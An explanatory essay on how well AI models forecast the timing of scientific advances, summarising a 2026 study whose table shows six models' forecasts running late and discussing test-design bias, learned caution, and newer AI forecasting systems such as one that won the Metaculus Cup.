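AI models are close to being experts with no careers to protect, so they could make it easier to compare forecasters who have a stake in the answer with forecasters who don't. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The main results cover advances that appeared after each model's training data ended, so the model had to predict them instead of remembering them. One task was to name the month in which an advance would become public.

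| Model | Training data end | Average error | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 4.9 months late | 4 months late |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 9.5 months late | 6.5 months late |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 12.6 months late | 13 months late |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 15.7 months late | 10 months late |
| GPT-OSS | June 2024 | 25.6 months late | 12 months late |
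| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 35.9 months late | 26 months late |

On average, all six predicted dates that were too late. One advance was a pair of drugs that made morphine relieve pain better in mice without added side effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 called it "a fairly specific pharmacological breakthrough" and predicted November 2029, but the result came out in December 2025.

Part of this lateness comes from the design of the test, which covered only advances that had already happened. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to an advance arriving at any time in the next ten years, and so forecasts five years. If the test includes only advances that came within two years, every such forecast will be at least three years late, even if the model's probabilities were perfect. Early scores for the AI Impacts milestones have the same problem.

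The design can't explain everything, however. The training data of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o end only two months apart, so the two models faced nearly the same advances. GPT-4o's average error was still 31 months larger, so something about the models themselves must account for the difference. Wu and colleagues also found that giving models more information from before the cutoff improved their forecasts but didn't remove the errors, so missing knowledge was only part of the problem.

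A model has no salary or reputation to defend, so late forecasts can evidently arise without a personal stake. But people who do have salaries and reputations to defend wrote most of the text that models learn from, and models may have learned caution from it. Companies also train models to avoid bold claims. Caution learned from human writing can't fully explain the late forecasts, because Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o presumably learned from much of the same writing and their forecasts still differed greatly.

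AI systems built for forecasting have since become much better. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in September 2026. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), their main advantage is speed, which lets them base almost every part of a forecast on detailed analysis and on how often similar things have happened. That works well for elections and papal travel, but past frequencies are a poor guide to something that has never happened.

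In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the writer asked a system built by the company FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system researched vaccines, nasal sprays and air cleaning, and put the chance at 7%, on the grounds that halving colds in 14 years would be extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". The estimate may well be right, but this reasoning leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up medical research, and a person with no stake in the answer could easily leave it out too.
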